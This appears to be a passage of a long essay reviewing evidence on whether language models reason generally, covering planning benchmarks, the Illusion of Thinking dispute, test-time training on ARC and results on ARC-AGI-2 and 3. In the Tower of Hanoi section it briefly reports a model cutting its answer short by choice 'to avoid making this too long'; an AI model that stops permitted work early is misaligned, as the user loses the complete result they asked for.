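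In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) did more than rename the parts of Blocksworld. They rewrote it as an abstract problem about changing a graph. Gemini 3 Pro still found the shortest possible plans, though it failed occasionally from about 90 goal blocks and always above 150. A small change in structure hurt its plans more. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the order of clearing mattered, its valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary. The model seems to have had an excellent method for the first kind of problem and a less efficient one for this close variant.

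### Small changes to simple problems

Benchmarks such as GSM-Symbolic apply controlled changes to grade-school arithmetic problems. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) applies similar changes to a single short puzzle about a girl called Alice. In a typical version, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister.

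The researchers varied the problem without changing its structure or difficulty. Accuracy still fluctuated strongly, and many models with high scores on standard benchmarks solved almost none of the problems. Control problems with a similar form ruled out basic trouble reading the text or the numbers as the cause. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better, but their accuracy also fluctuated.

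This result is harder to excuse than the Blocksworld one, since a person should have no trouble with the new versions. A solver that had understood "add one for Alice" would do equally well with six sisters or four. The named reasoning models are old by now, though, and the results don't show how the newest ones would do.

Counting is an even simpler test. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan had more than 100 model variants, including recent ones, count how often one symbol occurs in a row of identical symbols. Each variant was accurate up to some length, after which its accuracy dropped abruptly, and it often gave a round number such as 500 that was far from the true count. Newer models often had higher limits, but extra reasoning helped little. For several models, changing the symbol or the separator moved the limit, which would be unexpected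 if they were applying the rule "add one for each item". Dai and Fan infer that the models use a limited set of internal states, much like counting on fingers.

A person would also lose track in a long row of identical letters without using a finger to keep their place. The result is good evidence that models apply even trivial rules unreliably over long inputs, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can find a rule, which is the skill at issue in ARC.

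### Longer puzzles and the argument over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, made four puzzles larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. The others involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

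Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini handled small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. More samples didn't help with the largest puzzles, and neither did telling the models the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

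*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, identified a clear mistake in the study's river puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study counted the models' failures on such cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, gives the same limit. The mistake invalidates the results on the large river puzzles but not those on the other three puzzles.

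Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, 12 discs need 40,950 tokens and 13 need 81,910, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. But most models failed before nine discs, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models cut their answers short by choice, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun in which no answer reached the limit of 30,000 tokens, so a shortage of tokens was not the main cause of failure.

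Occasional slips could explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes the 31 moves for five discs in 73% of attempts, but the 511 moves for nine discs in only 0.6%, even though its grasp of the puzzle is the same. But slips don't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles, which also happened in the tests with random grammars.

When Lawsen instead requested a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models usually wrote a correct one, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. These models could clearly produce the algorithm, but they could easily have retrieved it, because the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise. Models have also produced longer solutions since then. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator-control problem.

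### Three ways for a problem to be new

A longer puzzle is new in a rather dull way, because the old method still works. Dziri (2025), in *OMEGA*, describes a mathematics benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI that distinguishes this from more demanding kinds of novelty. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights, with 1,000 training problems in each setting, and then tested them on problems of three kinds:

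| Kind of generalisation | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Easier versions of a problem | Harder versions | Up 19 points on moderately harder ones, little gain on the hardest |
| Compositional | Two skills separately | Problems that need both | Little transfer |
| Transformative | Problems that a standard method solves | Problems where that method fails | Usually near zero |

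On problems like those in training, accuracy rose by 38 points on average. In one compositional test, the models had learned to find greatest common divisors and to solve polynomial equations, but did badly when they had to use the result of the first problem to solve the second. This agrees with the finite-field experiment described earlier, in which models trained only on single problems did not learn to chain them.

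The transformative problems come closest to what Chollet means by intelligence, and the near-zero scores are what he would predict. But results from small models with a modest amount of extra training are weak evidence of what the largest models can do. The tests of stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, mainly concerned difficulty. Adding two or three steps to a problem could reduce accuracy from 80% to almost zero. In about 38% of its wrong responses, DeepSeek-R1 had found the right answer at some point but failed to select it.

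### Have the goalposts moved?

The dispute mattered to eggsyntax because it affects forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thought that also works in new situations. If language models can't do it, and neither larger models nor added tools will fix that, dangerous AI is at least one breakthrough further away.

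The essay left the question open but listed three findings as the most convincing evidence against generality. Models did badly on ARC, were poor at planning trips and meetings, and did badly at Blocksworld, failing almost completely when it was disguised. The evidence on trips and meetings was shaky because a commenter found quite a few errors in the paper it came from. The failure on disguised Blocksworld was the strongest reason to doubt that larger models would solve the problem.

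Within four months, o1-preview's results on both versions of Blocksworld had changed eggsyntax's mind. A note at the top of the essay now describes them as a significant reason to think that language models can reason generally. In a review 18 months after publication, eggsyntax wrote that essentially all the evidence that had seemed most compelling had stopped applying to the best models within those four months, and complained of "a fair amount of goalpost-moving" by sceptics. In a later summary, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax considers the question settled and is 80% confident that language models will come to do most cognitive tasks as well as most people, if progress continues as expected.

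The reversal was a little hasty. Scores on disguised problems had risen from almost nothing to 52.8%, but o1-preview's score still fell by nearly half when only the words changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 6%, which supports eggsyntax's conclusion much better.

Some sceptics deny that such improvements count at all. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 essay, collects errors that seem strange in models able to do much harder things. GPT-4.5 said that a sliding puzzle solvable in 15 moves needed at least 30. One player beat o1 at tic-tac-toe repeatedly with the same strategy in one conversation, which is an anecdote but a telling one for Claim B. The essay predicts that AI companies will be able to fix every listed failure, and says in advance that later success on them would be "zero evidence" of general intelligence. On this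 view, the important fact is that all the earlier training failed to generalise to such easy tasks.

The author announced this beforehand, so it doesn't change the standard after the fact, and simple probability supports most of it. Suppose a future model would pass a published test 95% of the time if it reasons generally, and 90% of the time if it doesn't, because its makers have trained it on similar tasks. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of general reasoning by only $0.95/0.90\approx1.06$. On a new kind of test that nobody could have prepared for, the figures might be 90% and 30%, so one pass would triple the odds and five independent passes would multiply them by 243.

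By the same calculation, sceptics must give weight to success on new problems. The disguised planning problems are partly new, since Corrêa and colleagues generated them for the study and Gemini did not identify half of the kinds of problem. But those kinds come from a public planning competition, and a company could have trained its model on other disguised planning problems.

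## Experiments that let the weights change during use

If frozen weights keep language models from adapting to new problems, letting the weights change during use should help. Test-time training briefly updates a model's weights on a problem's examples before the model tries to solve it. ARC competitors have used this method since 2023. Test-time training is the most direct test of Chollet's remark about freezing, because researchers can run the same model with and without the updates.

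### Training on a single puzzle

Every example in an ARC puzzle comes with its answer, so it can serve as training data. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe a typical procedure. For the puzzle with the 8s, in which one coloured cell spreads over a two-by-two grid, it would work like this:

1. Leave out one example. The program hides the output of one of the three examples and makes it the question, with the other two as its examples. Repeating this for each example, with the other two in either order, gives six small puzzles with known answers.
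2. Make altered copies. Rotations and reflections turn each small puzzle into eight, and swapping colours produces more, up to a limit of 250.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to predict the outputs in these small puzzles. The original weights stay as they were.
4. Answer the real puzzle. The adapted model solves several rotated or flipped versions of it, software turns the answers back, and a vote picks two to submit.
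5. Delete the adapter and start the next puzzle from the original weights.

The usual adapter is called LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$, training adjusts two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the model then uses

$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter contains only 65,536. Unlike the correction that Dherin and colleagues derived for a context, this one stays the same for every token until the program deletes it.

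The altered copies add data and rule out some wrong rules that fit the original examples. For instance, filling the grid with the largest number in the left column works for all the original examples but fails on copies in which a rotation or reflection has moved the coloured cell to the right. But the copies also add the designers' knowledge that an ARC puzzle remains valid when someone rotates or recolours it, which the examples don't contain.

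### Jack Cole's early results

Chollet told Patel that Jack Cole's system would score 1 or 2% without test-time training. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) tested three sizes of the language model LongT5 on the 100 private ARC puzzles. They updated all the weights instead of training an adapter.

| Model | Direct answer | Voting, weights frozen | Voting after weight updates |
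|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, full training on ARC-like puzzles | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about a tenth of that training | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, about a tenth of that training | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Chollet's figure was somewhat low for the main model. With the weights frozen, voting over rotated and flipped versions of a puzzle raised the model's score to 13%. But he was right that updating the weights was important, since it tripled that score. With further improvements, the method reached 58% on the private puzzles in 2024.

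Cole and Osman give two explanations for the gain. The first is that training on the examples can correct a wrong idea that affects how the model interprets every grid, such as that the thinnest line matters when the rule concerns the line that crosses no others. The second is that training can make a model more precise when it has the right rule but gets a cell or two wrong. Only the first resembles learning a new rule, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

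### How much the updates contribute

Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama models on synthetic puzzles and then added test-time training. This raised the score of a model with 1 billion weights from 5% to 29% on 80 of ARC's public evaluation puzzles, and that of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400. Starting from a stronger model that another team had trained for ARC, they reached 53.0%. Adding that team's program search raised the score to 61.9% according to the paper's text, or 62.8% according to its results table.

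They also removed parts of the method one at a time on the 80 puzzles. Without altered copies, the 1-billion-weight model solved 55% fewer puzzles. It solved 38% fewer when it trained on single input-output pairs instead of small puzzles with examples of their own, and 24% fewer when it used one adapter for all the puzzles.

The rise from 18.3% to 47.1% includes the effect of voting over transformed versions. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective*, measured the effect of each step separately. Their 8-billion-weight model solved 18.3% of the public evaluation puzzles after fine-tuning. Test-time training, which updates the weights, raised this by about 26 points to 44.5%. Generating answers from 16 altered versions of each puzzle and choosing the best added about 27 points, bringing the score to 71.6%.

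This search was much smaller than Greenblatt's. The program listed every answer that the model gave a probability above 9%, which produced about nine candidates per puzzle. The model then scored each candidate in all 16 versions of the puzzle, and the program multiplied the probabilities, because a wrong answer that looks plausible in one orientation often looks unlikely in another.

In *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on the harder second version of ARC. Their LongT5 model has only about 200 million weights. It generates and ranks around 180 candidate grids per puzzle, and solved 27% of the semi-private puzzles. On 177 new handwritten puzzles, they also measured coverage, meaning how often the right grid was among the candidates.

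| Version | Right grid among candidates | Solved in two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.1% | 46.1% |
| No weight updates | 29.9% | 13.6% |
| No filter for impossible grids | 69.8% | 32.0% |
| Ranking mainly by frequency | 68.2% | 41.7% |

Changing the filter or the ranking hardly affects coverage, while removing the weight updates cuts it by more than half. Selection is essential to the final score, but most of the correct answers wouldn't be there to select without the updates. The updates also made selection easier. The system submitted the right grid for about two thirds of the puzzles it covered, compared with less than half when the weights were frozen.

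Test-time training also produced the winning entry in the 2025 ARC competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team NVARC won with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. Small differences between such scores mean little. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a very small network whose score varied from 3.33% (four puzzles out of 120) to 6.67% (eight puzzles) with minor changes in procedure.

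### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet also had reservations about Cole's method because the model had practised on millions of generated ARC puzzles, whereas a five-year-old can do well without ever having seen such a test. If the practice puzzles include most of the rules in the test, a weight update may only help the model pick the right rule.

Cole and Osman call this practice indispensable for the best results, and their table supports them. The large model, despite its lighter training, beat the base model when the weights were frozen, but the base model was well ahead after the updates. Cole and Osman argue that a model learns general habits from practice, such as preferring simple rules and checking an idea against every example, so the updates can deal with the particular puzzle. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues generated more than 2.3 million practice puzzles for the same purpose.

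Franzen and colleagues limited this advantage by fine-tuning their model only on new instances of the 400 public training puzzles, because larger collections might contain the ideas behind the evaluation puzzles. Test-time training still more than doubled the model's score. The training puzzles were made to teach the basic concepts, so the model had some preparation, but it did not have millions of rules to choose from.

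Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used no earlier training at all. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights, which start at random values, and it trains for about 20 minutes on one puzzle. It looks for a short description of the whole puzzle and may fill in the missing grid however it likes. The quantity it minimises is

$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)+\text{cross-entropy}$$

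The network turns a list of random numbers, drawn with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, into a complete set of grids. The KL term measures how much information about the puzzle those numbers carry, and the cross-entropy measures how badly the resulting grids match the known ones. In the puzzle with the 8s, it takes less information to store each pair's colour once and have the network spread it over the output grid than to store every output cell separately. A network that spreads the colour this way also fills the missing grid with 8s.

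CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. It trained only on the puzzle it was solving, so it can't have retrieved the rules from earlier training data. Changing weights on a single puzzle can therefore sometimes find a rule from scratch. Much of the success came from its designers, who built in operations such as shifting a grid by one cell and made the network treat rotated and recoloured puzzles alike. An ordinary image network that also trained only on the target puzzle solved 0.75%.

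### Frozen models with similar scores

Test-time training is not strong evidence for Claim B, that a frozen model cannot learn in use, because frozen models that wrote programs did about as well as the systems that updated their weights. Chollet and colleagues made roughly the opposite case in their report on the 2024 competition. They stated that no frozen model that answered directly had scored above 11%, and concluded that such models cannot generalise to new tasks.

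| System | Method | Public puzzles | Unpublished puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, GPT-4o | Frozen, thousands of programs | 42% | 43% |
| Berman, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Frozen, up to 500 programs | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Weight updates and program search | 62.8% | 47.5% |
| Franzen and colleagues | Weight updates | 71.6% | 53.5% |

The comparison on unpublished puzzles is approximate because the last system's score comes from an earlier version of the method, tested on the fully private set. Both systems with weight updates did much worse on unpublished puzzles than on public ones. The gap was 15 points for Akyürek and colleagues' system, compared with 5 for Berman's frozen model. The organisers treated any gap above 10 points as a sign of overfitting.

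Long chains of thought can also replace weight updates. OpenAI's o3, whose weights don't change while it works, scored 82.8% on the public puzzles. Chollet and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and 54% when a program from the company Poetiq made it check and revise its answers. These frozen models may also have been trained on ARC-style puzzles. Gemini used ARC's standard colour names for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours.

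The clearest advantage of test-time training is its low cost. Franzen and colleagues spent about 2 cents per puzzle with an 8-billion-weight model, compared with $17 for o3. Poetiq's method cost $31 per puzzle on the harder set. This counts in favour of weight updates by Chollet's standard of efficiency, though the saving is smaller if the cost of the model's earlier training is included.

### What the gain proves

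A test without ARC-style practice gives a better idea of what weight updates add to a prompt. Akyürek and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, with ten worked examples for each. An 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 50.5% with the examples in its prompt and 57.8% after also training on them. The frozen model therefore failed to use some of the information in its context.

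The format of the training mattered more than simply changing the weights. Training on the ten examples one at a time gave a score of only 51.5%. Most of the gain came only when the model trained on small tasks that each included other examples, as in the ARC procedure. This suggests that the updates work largely by making the model better at learning from its context. Performance improved greatly on matching brackets but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on working out true-or-false expressions step by step.

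A gain from test-time training also doesn't show that a task was new to the model. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) argues that even large models lack the capacity to represent everything in their training data well, and that updates let them use that capacity for the few concepts a task needs. If so, updates can help with familiar tasks too. Chollet and colleagues' 2024 report describes test-time training as a shallow recombination of the many specialised functions already in a model. If that is right, unfreezing the weights doesn't by itself produce the deep recombination that Chollet says language models lack.

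These experiments therefore support the claim that frozen models, especially small ones, often learn less from a few examples than the same models do when their weights can change. This claim is weaker than B, and the experiments don't show that learning requires weight changes.

### Learning that lasts

The narrower complaint that a frozen model keeps nothing once its context ends is still valid, however well the model adapts within that context. Most test-time training has the same limitation because the adapter is deleted after each puzzle. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means improving over weeks or months of work.

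Patel defended language models against Chollet in 2024 but made this complaint himself a year later. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he says he spent perhaps more than 100 hours getting models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rates the results five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked, but he writes that "LLMs don’t get better over time the way a human would".

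Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Patel thinks nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became. He expected that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, and he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person.

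Patel also pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying for specially built training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this would make little sense if models were close to learning as people do. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about the problem, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

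### Notes, memory files and long contexts

The usual reply is that a model can keep what it has learned outside its weights, in notes, files or a very long context. Patel's experience gives this reply some support. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the results, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs. He complained that the model lost this understanding when the session ended. But the weights had not changed during the session, so everything the model had picked up was in the context, and it was lost because that text was deleted. Loading the same transcript into the same model the next day would restore its behaviour, apart from the randomness of sampling.

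But keeping all the text takes a lot of computation. At 20,000 tokens a day, 250 working days produce 5 million tokens, and a standard transformer compares each new token with every stored one. Systems therefore shorten the text they keep. Patel notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, periodically condenses a session into a summary, and that it often undid improvements afterwards because the summary had left out the reasons for them. He expects summaries to work worse outside programming, where less of the important information is already written down. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues suggest small weight updates as an alternative to long contexts, since an adapter's size doesn't grow with the amount of material.

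A deeper objection is that a model may be unable to use a complete record. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that examples can only help a learner choose among the ideas it can already consider, and that a larger context doesn't add new ones. The recall method in the regression experiments had this problem. Transformers with more varied training avoided it by learning a method for finding new rules. The dispute over long contexts therefore depends on the original dispute, about how general the learning methods in a large language model are.

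Patel's examples don't settle that dispute. A model that edits transcripts badly may be forgetting his corrections, or it may be a poor editor even when it can see them all. Giving it the complete record would help distinguish these explanations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a sensible middle position in his reply to Patel, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks continual learning remains unsolved, but that AI may be able to do a great deal without it.

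### Carrying lessons from one task to the next

A good test would give the same model a long series of tasks, once with a growing file of notes and once with lasting weight updates. The ARC systems provide only parts of this comparison.

Akyürek and colleagues tried training one shared adapter on examples from many tasks. It hurt performance on ARC, probably because the puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so training on one interferes with another. Sharing improved the score on BIG-Bench Hard, where the instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart. For example, training on logic problems with five objects also improved performance on those with three. Lasting updates can therefore build up useful skills or overwrite them, depending on the tasks.

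Pourcel and colleagues also trained their five models on the models' own attempts at ARC puzzles. The models thus learned from experience across tasks, but in separate rounds of training rather than while they worked. Eric Pang's ARC system stores what it learns outside the weights. According to Chollet and colleagues' 2025 report, it builds a library of reusable program parts as it searches and uses them to guide its search for further programs.

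Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues tested a simpler kind of memory. For each new puzzle, their program looked up the most similar training puzzles and added them to the data used to update the weights. Across twelve settings, the change in score ranged from −2.7 to +0.9 points, so the memory gave no clear benefit. The model had probably already learned what it could from those puzzles, and a puzzle that looks similar may follow a different rule.

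## Reasoning models on the three versions of ARC

By December 2024, systems that updated their weights and frozen models that wrote programs had both reached about 54% on ARC's unpublished puzzles. Then a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which was also frozen but wrote its reasoning in words instead of Python, scored more than 20 points higher.

### Six samples and a thousand samples

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on the 100 semi-private puzzles. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3-preview solved 75.7%, at an estimated $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it solved 87.5%, at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. On the 400 public puzzles, the scores were 82.8% and 91.5%. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

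Going from 6 samples to 1,024 takes 7.4 doublings, so o3's gain of 11.8 points averages about 1.6 per doubling, compared with Greenblatt's figure of 3 for GPT-4o. Part of the difference arises because o3 already solved three quarters of the puzzles with 6 samples, which left less room for improvement. Comparing the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved puzzles, partly corrects for this. Each doubling multiplied o3's odds by about 1.12, and GPT-4o's by about 1.23 between 8 and 1,024 programs. A likely reason for the remaining difference is that software could run GPT-4o's programs on the examples and discard the failures, but could not test o3's answer grids this way. ARC Prize's report does not explain how the system chose its submissions from the samples.

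The six-sample run is the better test of Claim A, that sampling and selection account for the scores. Choosing among six samples can make an answer at most six times as likely, a gain of 2.6 bits. Greenblatt's method needed 2,048 programs per puzzle to solve 43% of the semi-private set. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he estimated that reaching 70% on the public puzzles would take about two million samples. o3 passed 70% with six samples, so most of its advantage must have arisen within the individual samples.

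OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, about 300 of them. ARC publishes those puzzles for training, and Greenblatt had tuned his prompts on them too. OpenAI gave no further details, so nobody outside the company knows whether it also generated similar puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version trained without the ARC puzzles to compare. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

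### Chollet's revised view

Three months earlier, o1-preview had solved only 18% of the semi-private puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described o1 as a shift from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and predicted that such models would still struggle with problems that required "brand new reasoning on the fly".

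Chollet changed his assessment when he saw o3. He still held that older language models only retrieve stored programs, but he wrote in ARC Prize's report that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm" because it can recombine stored programs into a new one for a given task. The new program is the chain of thought, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the model writes and then follows.

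He supposed that o3 found these instructions by search, and he compared this to the way AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, chooses moves. AlphaZero extends several lines of play, uses a neural network to judge them and spends more effort on the promising ones. He suggested that a second model might judge o3's partial chains of thought in the same way, though he labelled this speculation.

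Chollet had two reservations about the method. A computer can't run English instructions to check whether they reproduce the examples, so the judge may make mistakes on unfamiliar problems. He also thought o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned without human examples. He did not consider o3 a general intelligence, because it failed some very easy puzzles. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 9% of the public set.

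*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an ARC Prize Foundation paper that Chollet worked on, also credits reasoning models, but not base models, with some real ability to handle new tasks. It adds that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. The paper argues that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. This is too generous to people, who also reason much worse in fields they don't know.

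### A search or one long chain?

Chollet suspected a search because one puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens. By ARC Prize's totals, o3 wrote 5.7 billion tokens in the larger semi-private run, or 57 million per puzzle. That is about 56,000 per sample, the same as in the six-sample run. A model can write that much in one continuous chain, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the total was so large because o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. A sample could still contain hidden branches, but the token count isn't evidence of them.

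OpenAI's later publications also describe a chain. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its models write private reasoning messages before they reply or use a tool, and these messages stay in the conversation history. The description doesn't mention a tree of alternatives or a separate judge. Open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can run, write one token after another like any other language model. Outsiders can't be sure about commercial systems, though. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that a company's interface is a black box and that a model may be using tools behind it.

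Suppose that, in the puzzle with the 8s, the system considers the rule "fill the grid with the largest number in the left column", notices that the test input has only zeros there, and moves on to a better rule. In a search, outside software would start both ideas and a judge would drop the bad one. Much of the score would then come from selection, as in Claim A, and the search program would deserve part of the credit for adapting. In a single chain, the model writes down the bad rule and why it fails, and that text changes the probabilities of everything it writes next. This is also selection in a sense, but the model does it by using what is in its context. If learning means adaptation, that counts against Claim B, that a frozen model cannot learn in use.

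It also weakens Chollet's statement that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", because writing one longer and better chain of thought requires different training but not a new kind of network.

### Was "frozen" a claim about weights?

In June 2024, Chollet called models frozen while explaining what Jack Cole's weight updates added, so it was natural to take this as a claim about weights. His later statements use another criterion. In 2025, according to The Decoder, an AI news site, he contrasted models that stay static during use with "test-time adaptation", in which a system modifies its own state to suit the problem. He counted writing a chain of thought as one form of it. A chain of thought changes only the context, so a model with fixed weights need not be static in Chollet's sense.

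The new criterion is hard to apply consistently. In Greenblatt's experiment, GPT-4o also wrote out its reasoning before each program, which changed its context in the same way. *ARC-AGI-3* traces test-time adaptation to the 2022 discovery that prompting a model to reason step by step improves its answers. If o3's chains of thought count as adaptation, GPT-4o's should count as a weak form of it, which is roughly what Greenblatt had claimed.

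The remaining disagreement is about models that answer without reasoning first. ARC Prize cites their poor scores on ARC-AGI-1 as evidence that they can only retrieve. GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored only about 10%. But the small transformers in the regression experiments worked out new functions from their prompts without writing any reasoning, so answering directly doesn't alone limit a network to retrieval.

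### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It keeps the example pairs and coloured grids, but a puzzle may combine several rules, apply them in sequence or use shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver must infer. People take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original puzzles.

The Decoder reported early scores of 0% for GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 and 1–2% for o3. Errors in long reasoning could explain some of the drop. A model that finds each rule 80% of the time would solve 33% of puzzles with five rules, and a score of 2% on such puzzles would require a success rate of about 46% per rule. The size of the drop is uncertain because these tests used a different version of o3, which was probably weaker than the preview.

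*ARC-AGI In 2026*, from Adaline Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle by December 2025. A year later, the benchmark was nearly saturated even for small, cheap systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24% the year before, and that four teams passed the 85% target. All the winning systems can run offline.

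*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of an open-weight Qwen model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The approach resembles Greenblatt's, but each copy can test and correct its own work before submitting it.

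These scores are weaker evidence of adaptation than they would have been in 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model invent ARC puzzles, solve them, keep the solutions that pass a check and train on the reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, some would be so similar to any test puzzle that it would hardly be new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the view that this has happened with both early versions, deliberately or not. One sign is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour names unprompted.

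### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and may be able to press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 secret. It made the secret games different so that practice on the public ones would help less.

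Scores depend on how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model earns

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for a fifteenth of the total, so a model that matches the human baseline on that level and finishes no others scores 6.7%.

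This makes the benchmark useful for Claim A. A system can't try thousands of solutions in the game and submit the best, because every attempt uses actions. Thinking uses none, however, so a model that has worked out the rules may still try many plans in its reasoning.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get that score by finishing only the first of five levels in each game, using nearly four times as many actions as the baseline. ARC Prize contrasted such scores with the statement that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games, so the gap between a typical person and the models was large, but only about half the gap between the models and 100%.

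The models improved quickly on the secret games:

| Model | Standard test | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (late 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
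| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 81.2% | not reported |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares Astra with the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among people who completed a level. With its memory features on, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is demanding because the baseline excludes people who gave up. Astra is still expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished.

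### What the model can remember between moves

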